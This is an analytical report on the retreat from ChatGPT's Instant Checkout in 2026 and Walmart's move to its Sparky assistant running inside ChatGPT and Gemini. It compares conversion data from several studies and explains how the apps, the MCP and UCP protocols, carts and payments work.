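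Lipsman's argument about retailers' motives has also held up well. He quoted Eric Seufert, another analyst, who thought retailers would resist outside agents because they want to control the customer relationship and sell advertising based on their own data. Seufert expected any deals to be narrow and to "tilt in favor of the platforms", meaning retail platforms. Walmart signed up for Instant Checkout about a week after Lipsman's essay appeared, which looked like a counterexample. The switch to Sparky, which lets Walmart choose the products and their order, is much closer to what Seufert described.

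In Media, Ads & Commerce's *Agentic Commerce Reality Check(mate)*, Lipsman later cited Walmart's low adoption and conversion in Instant Checkout as part of his evidence that AI was not taking transactions away from retailers. The essay also includes figures from the research firm Sensor Tower on Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. On average, 21% of Amazon sessions ended in a purchase, compared with 35% when the shopper asked Rufus one to three questions, 47% for four to ten, and 58% for eleven or more.

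Lipsman suggested that shopping may be a process of building conviction, and Rufus may well help with that. But a person who asks eleven questions about a mattress was probably already closer to buying one. The Rufus figures have the same weakness as Walmart's, except that here it makes the AI look more effective.

### Microsoft's Copilot figures

Microsoft has published much more favourable numbers for its assistant, Copilot. When the company launched Copilot Checkout in January 2026, Microsoft Advertising's *Conversations that Convert* (2026) claimed to merchants that shopping journeys with Copilot led to 53% more purchases within 30 minutes than journeys without it. When the user clearly intended to shop, a purchase was supposedly 194% more likely, or almost three times as likely. These numbers seem to directly contradict Walmart's figure.

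Both percentages come from Microsoft Advertising's *73% higher CTRs* (2025), published the previous August. According to a footnote, Microsoft looked at users of its Edge browser over Christmas 2024 (21 to 31 December), in the 30 minutes before and after they used Copilot. It inferred purchases from the addresses of the web pages they visited. Copilot Checkout did not exist yet, so neither percentage measures it, and any purchases happened on ordinary websites.

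The wording also changed between the two posts. In August, Microsoft applied the percentages to "journeys that led to a purchase", which excluded everyone who bought nothing. A comparison among buyers can indicate whether they bought sooner or bought more, but not whether Copilot made a person more likely to buy. In January, Microsoft presented the 194% as a measure of that likelihood. Microsoft also did not assign people to Copilot at random, and someone who asks an assistant which coat to buy is presumably more interested in buying one than the average person browsing the web.

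Microsoft's January post also includes an example from Brand Agents, its assistants that merchants put on their own websites. Alexander Del Rossa, a sleepwear retailer, recorded conversion more than three times as high in sessions where shoppers used the assistant. This ratio is the inverse of Walmart's, and it has the same problem of comparing different shoppers.

### Studies of visitors from chatbots

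Kaiser and Schulze provide the most careful independent evidence on the click-out half of Walmart's comparison. They used Google Analytics records from August 2024 to July 2025 for 973 shopping websites worldwide, supplied by Grips Intelligence, the data company that employed Kaiser. The records include more than 50,000 purchases by visitors from ChatGPT and 164 million by visitors from other sources, all made on the merchants' own websites.

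The main analysis covers the last six months. Kaiser and Schulze compared conversion rates (the share of visits that ended in a purchase) while holding the website, type of device and month constant. This keeps a shop with unusually high sales, or a busy month, from distorting the comparison between ChatGPT and other sources. The percentages below, which are derived from their estimates, compare odds rather than probabilities, but the two are nearly the same when only a few visits in a hundred end in a purchase.

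| Where the visitor came from | Likelihood of buying, compared with a ChatGPT visitor | Revenue per visit, compared with a ChatGPT visitor |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliate links | 86% higher | $3.57 more |
| Paid search | 45% higher | $1.95 more |
| Direct visits | 33% higher | $3.07 more |
| Email | 32% higher | $2.69 more |
| Links from other sites | 24% higher | $1.61 more |
| Unpaid search results | 13% higher | $1.01 more |
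| Paid social media | 53% lower | $0.72 less |

Visitors from ChatGPT were therefore less likely to buy than visitors from any of these sources except paid social media. The difference from unpaid search is not robust, since it lost statistical significance in five alternative analyses and reversed, though not significantly, in a sixth. ChatGPT's conversion rate rose over the year, but its average order got smaller, so revenue per visit improved only moderately.

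Kaiser and Schulze call their study descriptive and do not claim that ChatGPT caused the differences. They credited each sale to the last link the buyer followed. This method understates ChatGPT's influence, because a person who chose a camera in ChatGPT and then found the shop through Google would count as a search visitor.

On websites that sell complicated things, such as vehicles, financial products and business services, visitors from ChatGPT converted better than those from unpaid search, email and direct visits. In Frankfurt School's *Where ChatGPT already works in online shopping* (2026), Schulze said that ChatGPT's value is currently limited for simple purchases, but that it can organise information and make alternatives comparable for complex products. That was bad news for Instant Checkout, which seemed best suited to small, self-contained purchases. Lipsman had argued that a shopping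 agent is less likely to choose well when a purchase is complicated, and solves too small a problem when it is simple. The study fits the point about simple purchases but doesn't test the one about complicated purchases, because ChatGPT only gave these shoppers advice and links.

Earlier industry studies had produced very different results. Kaiser and Schulze cite a study of 100 websites in which visitors from ChatGPT converted at 6.7% and visitors from unpaid search at 3.9%. They also cite a study of a single website where the rates were 15.9% and 1.8%. Adobe, whose software measures traffic for many retailers, found in early 2025 that visitors from AI tools converted 9% less often than others.

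Adobe's newer figures favor AI traffic. EMARKETER's *From SEO to GEO* reported that AI visitors to US retail sites converted 42% better than other visitors in early 2026, after converting 38% worse a year earlier. Adobe put the advantage at 54% in May and 60% in July. *AI traffic drives higher sales for US retail sites* (Sugue, 2026) reported that it had reached 90% by September, the highest Adobe had recorded. Visits from other sources brought in 128% more revenue per visit than visits from AI tools in July 2025, but in September 2026 AI visits brought in 83% more.

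These results do not contradict Kaiser and Schulze's, because their data end in the summer of 2025, when Adobe also found AI visitors less likely to buy. Adobe draws on more than a trillion visits, but it compares all AI visitors with all other visitors and has published no adjustment for the shop or the product. Part of the improvement may come from people researching more inside the chatbot and clicking only once they have nearly decided. Adobe would not disclose what share of retailers' traffic comes from AI, according to Chief Marketer's *AI Delivers High-Value Shoppers to Retailers, New Data Finds*. Sensor Tower estimated the share at 0.6% during the 2025 holidays, up from 0.1% a year earlier, according to Lipsman's *An Agentic Commerce Reality Check*.

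Adobe's numbers suggest that by early 2026 Walmart was comparing Instant Checkout with shoppers who were unusually likely to buy. If Walmart's click-out visitors were 42% more likely to buy than ordinary visitors to its website, as Adobe found across US retailers, then Instant Checkout's conversion rate, at one third of the click-out rate, would be 47% of the ordinary rate. That would still be a poor result, but the gap would be about twofold instead of threefold.

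## OpenAI drops Instant Checkout and retailers choose replacements, March 2026

OpenAI confirmed that it was giving up on Instant Checkout before Walmart's conversion figure appeared on 18 March. The Information broke the story in the first week of March. An OpenAI spokesperson told the outlet that people would no longer buy directly from the product listings in ChatGPT's search results, but would instead buy through apps that other companies build to run inside the chatbot. OpenAI had started introducing retail apps the previous autumn, and Instacart, Target, Expedia and Booking.com already had them.

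### Three weeks in March

On 3 March, Shopify's president, Harley Finkelstein, told an investor conference that only about a dozen Shopify merchants were selling through AI tools, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. The next evening, at the Morgan Stanley conference, Danker called Instant Checkout the "most rudimentary version" of shopping in ChatGPT and "a very temporary moment in time", according to Walmart's transcript. He expected Sparky to replace it within a month. Other outlets had picked up The Information's story by 5 March, so the two companies' statements came within a day or so of each other.

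Walmart's figure followed two weeks later. On 24 March, OpenAI announced new product-search features, and Walmart's app, which includes Sparky, opened in ChatGPT on the web, with iPhone and Android versions due shortly. The Paypers reported that only paying subscribers had access at first and that free users would get it later in the spring.

The date the Buy buttons disappeared is less clear. Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* dates their removal to 4 March for both Shopify merchants and other retailers. But that evening, Danker described in-chat buying as something shoppers could do "today". According to TechInformed, OpenAI's documentation still listed Instant Checkout as available to approved partners after 24 March. Walmart's buttons probably remained for at least part of the time between 4 and 24 March.

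### Whether Walmart left or OpenAI closed the feature

OpenAI closed Instant Checkout for everyone, but Walmart was already leaving. Fortune (2026) reported that Melissa Bridgeford, who runs a company that makes shopping agents, blamed OpenAI's change of plan for the exit of early partners such as Walmart. Her explanation is incomplete, because Walmart's replacement was already well under way. On 4 March, Danker described how a customer would log in to Sparky inside ChatGPT and find the week's cart waiting, and the app opened 20 days later. Walmart had announced a similar plan for Gemini in January.

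Walmart moved to Sparky with OpenAI's cooperation, rather than walking out and causing OpenAI to give up on Instant Checkout. It could not have put Sparky inside ChatGPT otherwise, and Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026) describes the change as one that merchants made together with OpenAI. Neither company has disclosed who proposed it. OpenAI made its decision before Walmart's figure was published, so the publication cannot have prompted it, although OpenAI had presumably been watching the same weak sales for months.

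OpenAI wrote in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) that the first version of Instant Checkout "did not offer the level of flexibility" the company wanted, so merchants would use their own checkouts while OpenAI concentrated on helping people find products. A person familiar with the project told The Information that OpenAI made the change because people researched products in ChatGPT but didn't buy them there.

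A shortage of products can't be the only reason that few people bought through Instant Checkout. Millions of Etsy items were available through it, yet an Etsy spokesperson told Modern Retail that the feature had not produced a large volume of sales. Forrester also found, in a March 2026 survey of regular chatbot users in the US, UK and Canada, that completing a purchase was the least common use. The survey is weaker evidence, because Instant Checkout was never available outside the United States and covered few shops within it.

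Walmart said publicly that it left because shoppers disliked separate orders. At Morgan Stanley, Danker also talked about advertising. Brands pay Walmart to help sell their products, and Walmart does that partly by choosing which items shoppers see and in what order. ChatGPT made those choices under Instant Checkout, but Danker said that with Sparky, Walmart would play "exactly the same role" inside ChatGPT as in its own app. Walmart would have had this reason to switch even if the two conversion rates had been equal.

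Forrester raised another possibility, that OpenAI was making room for Amazon, which had announced a large investment in OpenAI on 27 February, and that Instant Checkout might return as an Amazon buy button. There was little evidence for this beyond the timing. Forrester also speculated that OpenAI's partnership with Shopify appeared to be over, but this was wrong, as Shopify launched a new ChatGPT integration on 24 March.

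### Practical obstacles

OpenAI had promised in September that more than a million Shopify merchants would join. Finkelstein's figure of a dozen may be slightly low. *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back* reported that Shopify had told Forrester a month earlier that the number was closer to 30 and climbing. Finkelstein blamed the AI companies and said Shopify was waiting for them to "open the doors", according to Retail Gazette's *OpenAI pulls back from in-chat shopping as ecommerce reality bites* (2026). According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users research products but won't buy there*, OpenAI had to set up each retailer individually, which would explain much of the delay.

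Inconsistent product data was another cause. The Information had reported earlier that OpenAI, Shopify and Stripe were still looking for ways to standardise merchants' product information. Shops describe the same goods differently. One may list a shirt once with six sizes while another lists each size separately, and a chatbot comparing the two shops has to match those listings to the same product.

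Stock was a related problem. Forrester noted that the product feeds usually covered whatever was on a merchant's website, with no stock set aside for sale through chatbots. Shoppers saw sold-out items and some exclusive products that retailers had never meant to sell there. Instant Checkout checked stock before taking payment, but only after the shopper had chosen an item.

As of February, OpenAI had also not built a system to collect state sales taxes and pay them to the states, The Decoder reported. US states generally make online marketplaces, rather than the sellers on them, responsible for collecting sales tax. If states treated ChatGPT as a marketplace, OpenAI would have to collect the tax, even though the merchant calculated it and was the legal seller.

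Futurism added refunds, cancellations, fraud prevention and consumer law to the list of burdens of running a storefront. Under OpenAI's design, merchants handled returns and most of the other burdens, so these are better reasons for a merchant to hesitate than for OpenAI to drop Instant Checkout.

Merchants also wanted features that Instant Checkout never got. In October, an executive at a large specialty retailer told Modern Retail that the service would need live stock levels, coupons, promotions, customer data, loyalty schemes and store pick-up to be "ready for prime time". Google added multi-item baskets and loyalty accounts to its own system the week before OpenAI's announcement of 24 March, according to Retail TouchPoints' *AI Shopping Update* (2026).

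OpenAI probably had the resources to overcome these obstacles, but doing so would have been expensive. Futurism argues convincingly that low sales gave OpenAI little incentive to try.

The retreat cost OpenAI its commission on these sales, at least for the time being. Shopify's new ChatGPT integration carried no extra fee, whereas merchants had previously owed OpenAI 4%. Retail Systems could not establish whether OpenAI would take a share of purchases made through apps. The Agentic Commerce Protocol remained in use, but its main purpose became carrying product listings and promotions into ChatGPT. Target, Sephora, Best Buy, The Home Depot and several other large retailers had already connected to it for that purpose.

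### Where shoppers pay now

Most retailers moved payment back to their own checkouts, but Gap and Etsy let people pay inside Google's assistant.

| Seller | Assistant | Where the shopper pays | Who runs the checkout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopify merchants | ChatGPT | The merchant's online store, in a window over the chat or a new browser tab | The merchant, using Shopify's software |
| Etsy | ChatGPT | Etsy's website | Etsy |
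| Etsy | Google's Gemini and AI Mode, Microsoft's Copilot | Inside the assistant | Google or Microsoft provides the screen |
| Gap | Google's Gemini and AI Mode | Inside the assistant | Google's service, connected to Gap through the Universal Commerce Protocol |
| Sephora | ChatGPT | Outside the chat at first, with payment in Sephora's app planned | Sephora |
| Target | ChatGPT | Target's checkout, through a Target account | Target |

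Target had announced a ChatGPT app four months earlier, on 19 November 2025, the same month that Walmart's pilot began. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported that shoppers would be able to buy several items, including fresh food, in one transaction and collect them from a store. Target gave the example of buying blankets, candles, snacks and slippers for a family movie night, which would have taken at least four separate purchases in Instant Checkout.

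Shopify changed course more sharply. In September 2025, it had promised sales inside ChatGPT with "no links or redirects", according to Digital Commerce 360 (2026). In the version that went live on 24 March, tapping a product in the ChatGPT phone app opens the merchant's own store over the conversation. On a computer, the store opens in a separate tab, as with an ordinary link. Merchants keep their subscriptions, bundles, prices and payment methods, according to Digital Commerce 360's account of Finkelstein's demonstration. Shopify described this as selling "in ChatGPT", a phrase it had also used for the checkout it was replacing.

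Shopify is still pursuing payment inside assistants. On the same day, it said its merchants would soon be able to sell directly within Gemini and Google's AI Mode, a conversational form of Google search, and it released a new embedded checkout for Copilot.

Etsy also treats the assistants differently. Since January 2026, signed-in US shoppers have been able to buy its items inside Gemini, AI Mode and Copilot, according to EcomCrew's *Etsy Reports $3.6B Q4, Eyes 2026 Growth With AI Push*. In ChatGPT, Etsy replaced Instant Checkout with an app that opens items on Etsy's website, released as a beta in May. Access to data was one reason for the change. An Etsy spokesperson said that Instant Checkout had mostly let the company see a transaction after it was complete, while an app could provide information earlier in the shopper's search, according to Mishra (2026), in *OpenAI shifts ChatGPT shopping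 plans to retailer-run apps*. Etsy risked little traffic by experimenting. PYMNTS's *Etsy Looks to Agentic AI and Mobile to Restart Growth* reported that AI assistants supplied less than 1% of its traffic at the end of 2025.

Sephora launched its ChatGPT app as a US pilot on 24 March (Sephora, 2026). Customers can link their loyalty accounts, get recommendations based on their beauty profiles and use benefits such as free-shipping promotions. Sephora planned to add payment inside the app later. Shoppers would then pay without leaving ChatGPT, as with Instant Checkout, but Sephora would control which products were shown and know who was buying.

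Gap went furthest towards payment inside an assistant. Gap Inc. (2026) announced on the same day that customers would be able to buy its clothes in Gemini and AI Mode. PYMNTS's *Gap Teams With Google for Agentic Clothing Shopping*, citing CNBC, called Gap the first major fashion brand to work with Google in this way. Clothes are hard to sell this way because shoppers worry about fit, so Gap also arranged for size recommendations to appear in the conversation.

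Google offers merchants two versions of this checkout. The usual version builds the merchant's checkout rules into Google's own screens. The other, available to some approved merchants, displays a customised checkout in an embedded window. Gap's announcement did not specify which it would use. The embedded version would give a retailer more control over the checkout's appearance, so retailers that accept payment inside an assistant don't always have to give up as much control as Walmart did.

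Marshal Cohen, chief retail adviser at the research firm Circana, told Modern Retail that many retailers resist handing over the sale because they want to show customers their other products. He said a retailer that only fills orders from a chatbot becomes a "commodity-based business". Retailers remained the merchant of record under Instant Checkout, but Retail TouchPoints mentioned that losing that position was another common worry.

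### Meta's earlier retreat

Meta had made a similar reversal the year before. It launched Shops on Facebook and Instagram in May 2020, and US merchants could take payment there or send buyers to their own websites. In 2023, Meta told all shops to use its checkout by April 2024, according to Value Added Resource's *Meta Phases Out Native Checkout Experience For Facebook & Instagram Shops*. It began moving checkout back to merchants' websites in June 2025.

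Meta said the change would give merchants more control and make their shops quicker to set up and maintain, according to Shopifreaks' *Meta ditches onsite checkout on Facebook and Instagram*. Its instructions to developers also mentioned that merchants could sell bundles and add-ons at checkout. These reasons are similar to OpenAI's appeal to "flexibility" and Walmart's wish to suggest more products. Meta and OpenAI, which both have huge audiences, found that merchants could do more with checkout on their own websites.

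Several differences limit the comparison. Meta ran its checkout for five years and for a time required merchants to use it, while Instant Checkout lasted about six months and reached few shops. Meta's checkout also let shoppers fill a cart before paying, so it did not have the one-item limit that Danker blamed for much of Walmart's trouble. Meta makes most of its money from advertising and could give up checkout fees fairly easily, while OpenAI had been counting on commissions as a new source of income.

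Meta also ended its retreat quickly, introducing a one-tap checkout for ads in the same week that OpenAI turned to product discovery. Shoppers who tap "Buy now" in a Facebook ad can pay with card details saved in Meta's wallet, and merchants choose whether to take part. According to Stripe, which handles some of the payments, the checkout runs on the Agentic Commerce Protocol, as Instant Checkout did.

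## How Sparky works inside ChatGPT and Gemini

Walmart replaced Instant Checkout with its own chatbot, Sparky, which runs inside ChatGPT. ChatGPT answers the shopper's first question and suggests products, and Sparky takes over once the shopper picks one from Walmart. Walmart first described this arrangement in January 2026 as part of its plan with Google, but launched it first in ChatGPT, on 24 March.

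### From a question to an order

At an investor event in January, Walmart's *ICR Conference* (2026), Danker gave the example of someone asking ChatGPT how to get red wine out of a carpet. Danker chose this example because the person wants advice and isn't thinking about shopping. ChatGPT explains how to treat the stain and shows some cleaning products, including a $15 stain remover from Walmart.

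When the shopper taps the stain remover, Sparky opens in a window within ChatGPT. Danker described this step in Walmart's Morgan Stanley transcript, three weeks before the launch. Apps in ChatGPT can also open in other ways. For example, users can ask for the Instacart app by name, and ChatGPT suggests it when they mention food or recipes. Walmart's app presumably works the same way, though Danker mentioned only the tap.

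Walmart has no say in what happens before the user taps, including whether ChatGPT shows a stain remover from Walmart or from a competitor. Danker expected Walmart to appear often because of its range, prices, delivery speed and reputation, and argued that a chatbot has to recommend good shops to keep people coming back. His argument is plausible, but Amazon or Target could make much the same one.

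Next, the shopper logs in to a Walmart account and links it to ChatGPT. Walmart can then see the shopper's Walmart+ membership status, past purchases and current cart.

The stain remover goes into that cart. In an example from Danker, reported by PPC Land, a customer adds peanut butter and foil on different days and a birthday gift shortly before paying, partly in the app and partly on the website. The cart synchronises across the app, the website and ChatGPT, so all three show the same items. The shopper can also leave ChatGPT without paying and finish the order in Walmart's app a day later.

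That last option will complicate any future comparison with Instant Checkout. If someone adds the stain remover in ChatGPT on Monday and pays in the app on Tuesday, Walmart could credit the sale to either. A conversion rate that counts only payments made inside ChatGPT would miss the order, while one that credits ChatGPT with the whole basket would include the peanut butter.

With the cart open, the shopper can talk to Sparky. In one example from Danker, a customer wants tyres, and Sparky asks what car they drive, whether they need one tyre or four, and whether they can wait until tomorrow. If they need the tyres today, they see only those in stock at the local store. Danker called Sparky more "goal-oriented" than ChatGPT or Gemini, which tend to end each answer by offering to do something else.

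Sparky also suggests products to go with the first one, which Instant Checkout could not do. It chooses which items to show and in what order, and it uses the customer's past purchases from the website and the stores. An example Walmart published in October 2026 shows the effect of this purchase history. A customer photographs a handwritten holiday list, and Sparky turns it into a cart of nine items costing $64.21. *Walmart's AI agent Sparky turns photos of handwritten lists into carts* (Rijo, 2026) describes how Sparky reports that the customer's usual bin bags are out of stock, picks the customer's usual store, and recommends options only for things the customer hasn't bought before. Walmart announced this feature for its own app, website and stores, so it may not work in ChatGPT.

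When a list says only "paper plates", Sparky picks the brand. Rijo notes that Walmart has not disclosed whether any of these picks are paid advertisements. Danker told the Morgan Stanley audience that advertising does not distort the choice much, because advertisers pay for sales and an irrelevant product won't sell. This is a good argument against showing dog food to someone who wants paper plates, but it is much weaker when two brands of paper plate would suit the customer equally well, because Walmart can then favour the one that pays more without losing sales.

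Finally, the shopper pays through Walmart's own payment systems, according to EMARKETER's *Walmart launches ChatGPT app, powered by Sparky*. A regular customer can use the card and address already on file with Walmart, and OpenAI doesn't need to collect a card number or pass on a payment token. This is merchant-controlled checkout, even though the shopper started in ChatGPT. Walmart can also split the order into several deliveries, which was awkward under the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP).

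### How an app runs inside ChatGPT

Companies build apps for ChatGPT with OpenAI's Apps SDK, a set of tools and instructions. The SDK uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools and data. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, published MCP in November 2024, and OpenAI adopted it in 2025.

A company that wants an app sets up an MCP server, a program on its own computers that gives ChatGPT a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and a list of the inputs it needs. A shop might offer one tool that searches its catalogue and another that adds a product to a cart. ChatGPT's model reads the descriptions, and when a tool fits the conversation, the model fills in the inputs and sends a request. For the wine stain, the request might be a search for carpet stain removers under $20. The shop's server runs the search and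 returns the results.

OpenAI's toolkit lets the server send a small web page along with the text results, so ChatGPT doesn't have to describe the products itself. ChatGPT displays the page inside the conversation in a sandbox, a closed-off frame that keeps the page from reading the rest of the chat. The page's buttons can call the shop's tools directly, so a shopper can tap "add to cart" without typing another message.

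Apps use OAuth for logins, the method behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google". ChatGPT sends the shopper to the shop's login page. After the shopper enters a password and agrees to the connection, the shop gives ChatGPT an access token, a long code that identifies the account in later requests. ChatGPT never receives the password. The access token is different from a payment token, which stands in for a card.

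MCP has no rules about products, carts or payment, which is probably its main advantage for Walmart. Each company designs its own tools, so Walmart can add a membership benefit or a second delivery slot without waiting for a change to a shared standard. ACP, for example, had no field for a membership. The disadvantage of MCP is that another shop's app may work quite differently, and ChatGPT's model has to handle both.

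In a typical ChatGPT app, ChatGPT's model writes the replies and the other company's server fetches information or carries out tasks. Walmart's app includes a second assistant, Sparky, with its own models. Danker said Sparky could make "slight tweaks to the look and feel" to match its surroundings, so a shopper might not notice where ChatGPT stops and Sparky starts. Walmart has not published the app's design, and it is unclear how much ChatGPT's model does after Sparky opens.

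### What passes between the companies

At the January conference, Danker said that what Walmart learns about customers through its own products and stores "stays within Walmart". OpenAI and Google would personalise their answers using what people do in their own products, and Walmart would do the same with its own records. The companies would share a few details to complete a transaction, for example so that Gemini could tell a shopper that an order was on its way. Customers would have to agree before any information was shared, according to Walmart's transcript.

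MCP makes it possible to keep that promise. A shop's server can send some data to ChatGPT's model and other data only to the page the shopper sees. Walmart could display a customer's full cart in the Sparky window while telling ChatGPT's model only that the customer had added an item. But MCP doesn't require a shop to do this, and Danker described a policy ten weeks before the ChatGPT version opened.

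Danker's answer covered the information Walmart gives to the AI companies, but the information Walmart receives may be more sensitive. When ChatGPT calls an outside tool, its model writes the request based on the conversation. If someone has been asking about weight-loss drugs, the request could be "protein powder" or "protein powder for a person taking a GLP-1 drug". The second might get a better recommendation, but it would reveal health information to Walmart, which could connect it to a name and address once the customer has logged in. Under OpenAI's developer rules, an app should ask only for the information its tools need. How Walmart and OpenAI apply that rule to Sparky is not public.

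It is also unclear whether OpenAI can read what a shopper types to Sparky, how long either company keeps it, and whether Walmart uses it to choose advertisements. But Walmart almost certainly gets more information than it did under Instant Checkout, because Sparky lets it record the shopper's follow-up questions and the products they rejected.

### The models behind Sparky

Sparky runs on open-source generative models and on retail models that Walmart trained on decades of its own data. Danker told WIRED that Walmart sends different questions to different models because "the quality of answers differs", according to PPC Land.

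Answering a question about how to clean a wool sweater takes general knowledge, which a large model has from its training on internet text. Answering a question about which detergent a household is likely to want depends more on shopping records. Sending each question to the better model should improve the answers, and a small model can handle easy questions at lower cost. But the system first has to identify the kind of question. If it sends the wool question to a model trained mainly on purchases, the customer may get a list of popular detergents, some of which could ruin the sweater.

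Walmart has not named the models behind Sparky. eWeek's *Walmart* speculated that Sparky might depend on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. Danker's description suggests that Sparky uses open-source models instead, though it doesn't rule out some use of the others.

Walmart also says Sparky uses "multi-agent orchestration" and "fallback handling". Orchestration means one program divides a request among several specialised agents. If a customer asks for everything needed for a birthday party, one agent might find the decorations while another checks what the nearest store has in stock. Fallback handling is what the system does when an agent fails. Sparky might then try another model or show ordinary search results, but Walmart has not said which.

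Much of what Sparky does depends on Walmart's purchase records and would be hard for an outside chatbot to copy. Danker gave the example of a customer who replaces laundry detergent every 56 days. On day 53, Sparky offers to add more to the cart. At the January conference, he described a subtler example. Walmart infers that a household that regularly buys gallons of milk probably has four people, and adjusts its estimate of how fast they use detergent. ChatGPT could do this only if the customer told it about every purchase, or if Walmart shared the records.

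In March, Danker admitted that Sparky was slow and gave weak answers often enough that some customers dismissed it as unreliable. Two months later, Walmart's chief executive, John Furner, told investors that Sparky's intelligence and response quality had improved by 40% since the start of the year, according to Barchart's *Walmart Q1 Earnings Call Highlights*. This figure is hard to interpret because it could mean that weak answers fell from 10% of the total to 6%, or that an internal score rose from 50 to 70. It also doesn't cover speed, which Danker had also criticized.

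### The agreement with Google

Walmart and Google announced their plan on 11 January 2026 at the National Retail Federation's annual show in New York, where Google also introduced the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP). Google developed the standard with Walmart, Target, Shopify and Etsy, according to RetailWire's *Walmart Partners with Google To Pioneer Agent-Led Commerce* (2026). Axios' *Walmart expands AI-powered shopping with Google Gemini* (2026) reported that Walmart was one of the first large retailers to adopt it.

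UCP does much of what ACP does. A retailer puts a file at a fixed address on its website that lists what its systems can do, such as take orders, link accounts and send delivery updates. An AI assistant reads the file and works out which of those functions it can use. This step, called discovery, lets an assistant work with a new shop without a custom connection. Gemini chooses products separately, using Google's Shopping Graph, a database of more than 50 billion product listings. Walmart expected its goods to appear in Gemini whenever they were relevant, for example when someone asked for advice about spring camping equipment.

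UCP links accounts through OAuth, so the customer logs in to Walmart and gives Google permission to connect. Checkout works much as it does under ACP, with the retailer's system setting prices, tax and delivery options. If the purchase needs a step the assistant can't handle, the retailer can send a link to its own checkout page, where the customer finishes the order.

Furner's example at the show was a fishing trip to Arkansas. Gemini would take into account the weather, the location, the customer's past purchases and the contents of their Walmart cart, and Walmart would deliver the gear and food to the hotel. This would be hard to do because Gemini would supply the weather and Walmart the purchase history, which Walmart had promised not to share with Google. It would work only if Sparky handled the personalization after Gemini handed the customer over, which is how Danker described the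 process two days later. He called Sparky's place in it "a window inside of Gemini".

Kang (2026) reported in *Walmart teams with Alphabet for AI-assisted shopping on Gemini* that the first version would let customers fill a basket with clothes, packaged food, household supplies and entertainment, but that fresh food, frozen food and marketplace goods would come later. The marketplace accounts for nearly all the items Walmart sells. Danker put it at almost half a billion items, while a typical large store holds between 150,000 and 180,000.

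The exclusion of fresh food also complicates the shared cart. Bananas and milk are among the items Walmart's app users buy most often through the search box, so they will be in many carts. If a customer finds a stain remover in Gemini and the cart already holds milk, Sparky could deliver everything together, leave the milk for a later order, or send the customer to Walmart's app. Walmart has not said which would happen.

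To shoppers, the Gemini plan and the ChatGPT app look very similar, since both have a Sparky window, a linked account and a shared cart. The ChatGPT app uses OpenAI's toolkit and MCP, while Walmart planned to reach Gemini through UCP. The technical difference is limited, because UCP can run over MCP, and a retailer can offer the same checkout functions through either protocol.

Payment could be a bigger difference. In ChatGPT, customers pay through Walmart's systems. For Gemini, Kang reported that customers would buy "directly on Gemini" with Walmart handling the orders, which doesn't make clear who would take the card details. A news report carried by LexisNexis said Gemini's shopping features would at first accept only cards linked to the shopper's Google account, with PayPal to follow, but it was describing Google's service in general and may not apply to Walmart. Asked by the interviewer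 at the January conference whether shoppers would still see a Walmart interface within Gemini, Danker said yes, so they would more likely use Walmart's own checkout.

Walmart has not disclosed what it would pay Google. When asked whether sharing revenue with the AI companies would hurt profit margins, Danker compared the arrangement to search advertising, where retailers have long paid to appear when people search for products. He said Walmart would judge it the same way, by whether it brought in sales that would not have happened otherwise.

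Mohamed Amer, a retail consultant on RetailWire's panel of commentators, criticized the whole approach. He argued that Walmart was giving only approved partners access to its product data, so customers could not send an agent of their choice. He also argued that customers could not tell whether an approved agent was working for them or for the companies' revenue. The first objection became somewhat weaker in October 2026, when Walmart introduced an Agent Gateway for outside agents (*Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers*, 2026). The second still applies to Sparky, because Walmart designs it and advertisers help pay for it.

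### The three $15 items again

With Sparky, the three $15 items from the earlier example go into one cart, so a customer without a Walmart+ membership pays $45 instead of $65.97.

A more realistic customer buys one $15 item in the chat and already has other things in a Walmart cart. The table uses the same $35 minimum for free shipping and $6.99 charge on smaller orders. Its figures apply if the customer has no membership, Walmart sells and ships everything, and the customer later buys whatever is in the cart.

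| Already in the Walmart cart | Total with Instant Checkout (two orders) | Total with Sparky (one order) | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $21.99 (one order) | $21.99 | $0 |
| $15 | $43.98 | $36.99 | $6.99 |
| $30 | $58.98 | $45.00 | $13.98 |
| $50 | $71.99 | $65.00 | $6.99 |

Customers save the most when their carts are worth between $20 and $35. These carts are too small to ship free on their own, but the extra $15 is enough to reach the minimum, so the customer avoids both charges. A customer with an empty cart saves nothing. Unlike Instant Checkout, Sparky can suggest another $20 of products to reach the minimum, but a customer who wants only a stain remover may find that annoying. On members' orders, Walmart gets the saving because it packs fewer boxes.

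Cart synchronisation therefore fixes the problem Danker blamed for the low conversion rate, at least for people who already shop at Walmart. It also lets Walmart recognise members and remind someone buying a television to add an HDMI cable. People unwilling to give a chatbot their card details can pay Walmart instead.

Goods from marketplace sellers will still often arrive in separate parcels with separate shipping charges. ChatGPT can still recommend the wrong stain remover before Sparky opens. If Sparky is slow, shoppers will notice it more in ChatGPT than in Walmart's app because ChatGPT has just answered them quickly.

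Shoppers now need to log in to a Walmart account, which is a new obstacle. With Instant Checkout, a ChatGPT subscriber with a saved card could confirm an address and tap "Buy". For regular Walmart customers, logging in takes a few seconds, and the account can stay linked afterwards. People who have never shopped at Walmart have to create an account and enter an address and a card number for a $15 purchase, and some will give up.

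ChatGPT had been bringing Walmart new customers at about twice the rate of search engines. These customers have no Walmart cart to sync and no purchase history for Sparky to use, so they get most of the new design's drawbacks and few of its benefits. Sparky may raise conversion among regular customers while lowering it among new ones. That difference wouldn't be visible in an overall conversion rate, so Walmart would need to report the two groups separately.

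### Where Sparky was available by December 2026

The March launch in ChatGPT's browser version is well documented, for example by the trade publication Retail Dive, but later steps are much harder to confirm.

| Where | Plan | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in a web browser, paying subscribers | Within a month of 4 March | Launched 24 March |
| ChatGPT in a web browser, free users | Later in the spring | Unconfirmed |
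| ChatGPT's iPhone and Android apps | Soon after the browser version | Unconfirmed |
| Google's Gemini | "Coming months" in January, then April | Unconfirmed |
| Anthropic's Claude | Walmart and Anthropic were in talks in March | No confirmed agreement |
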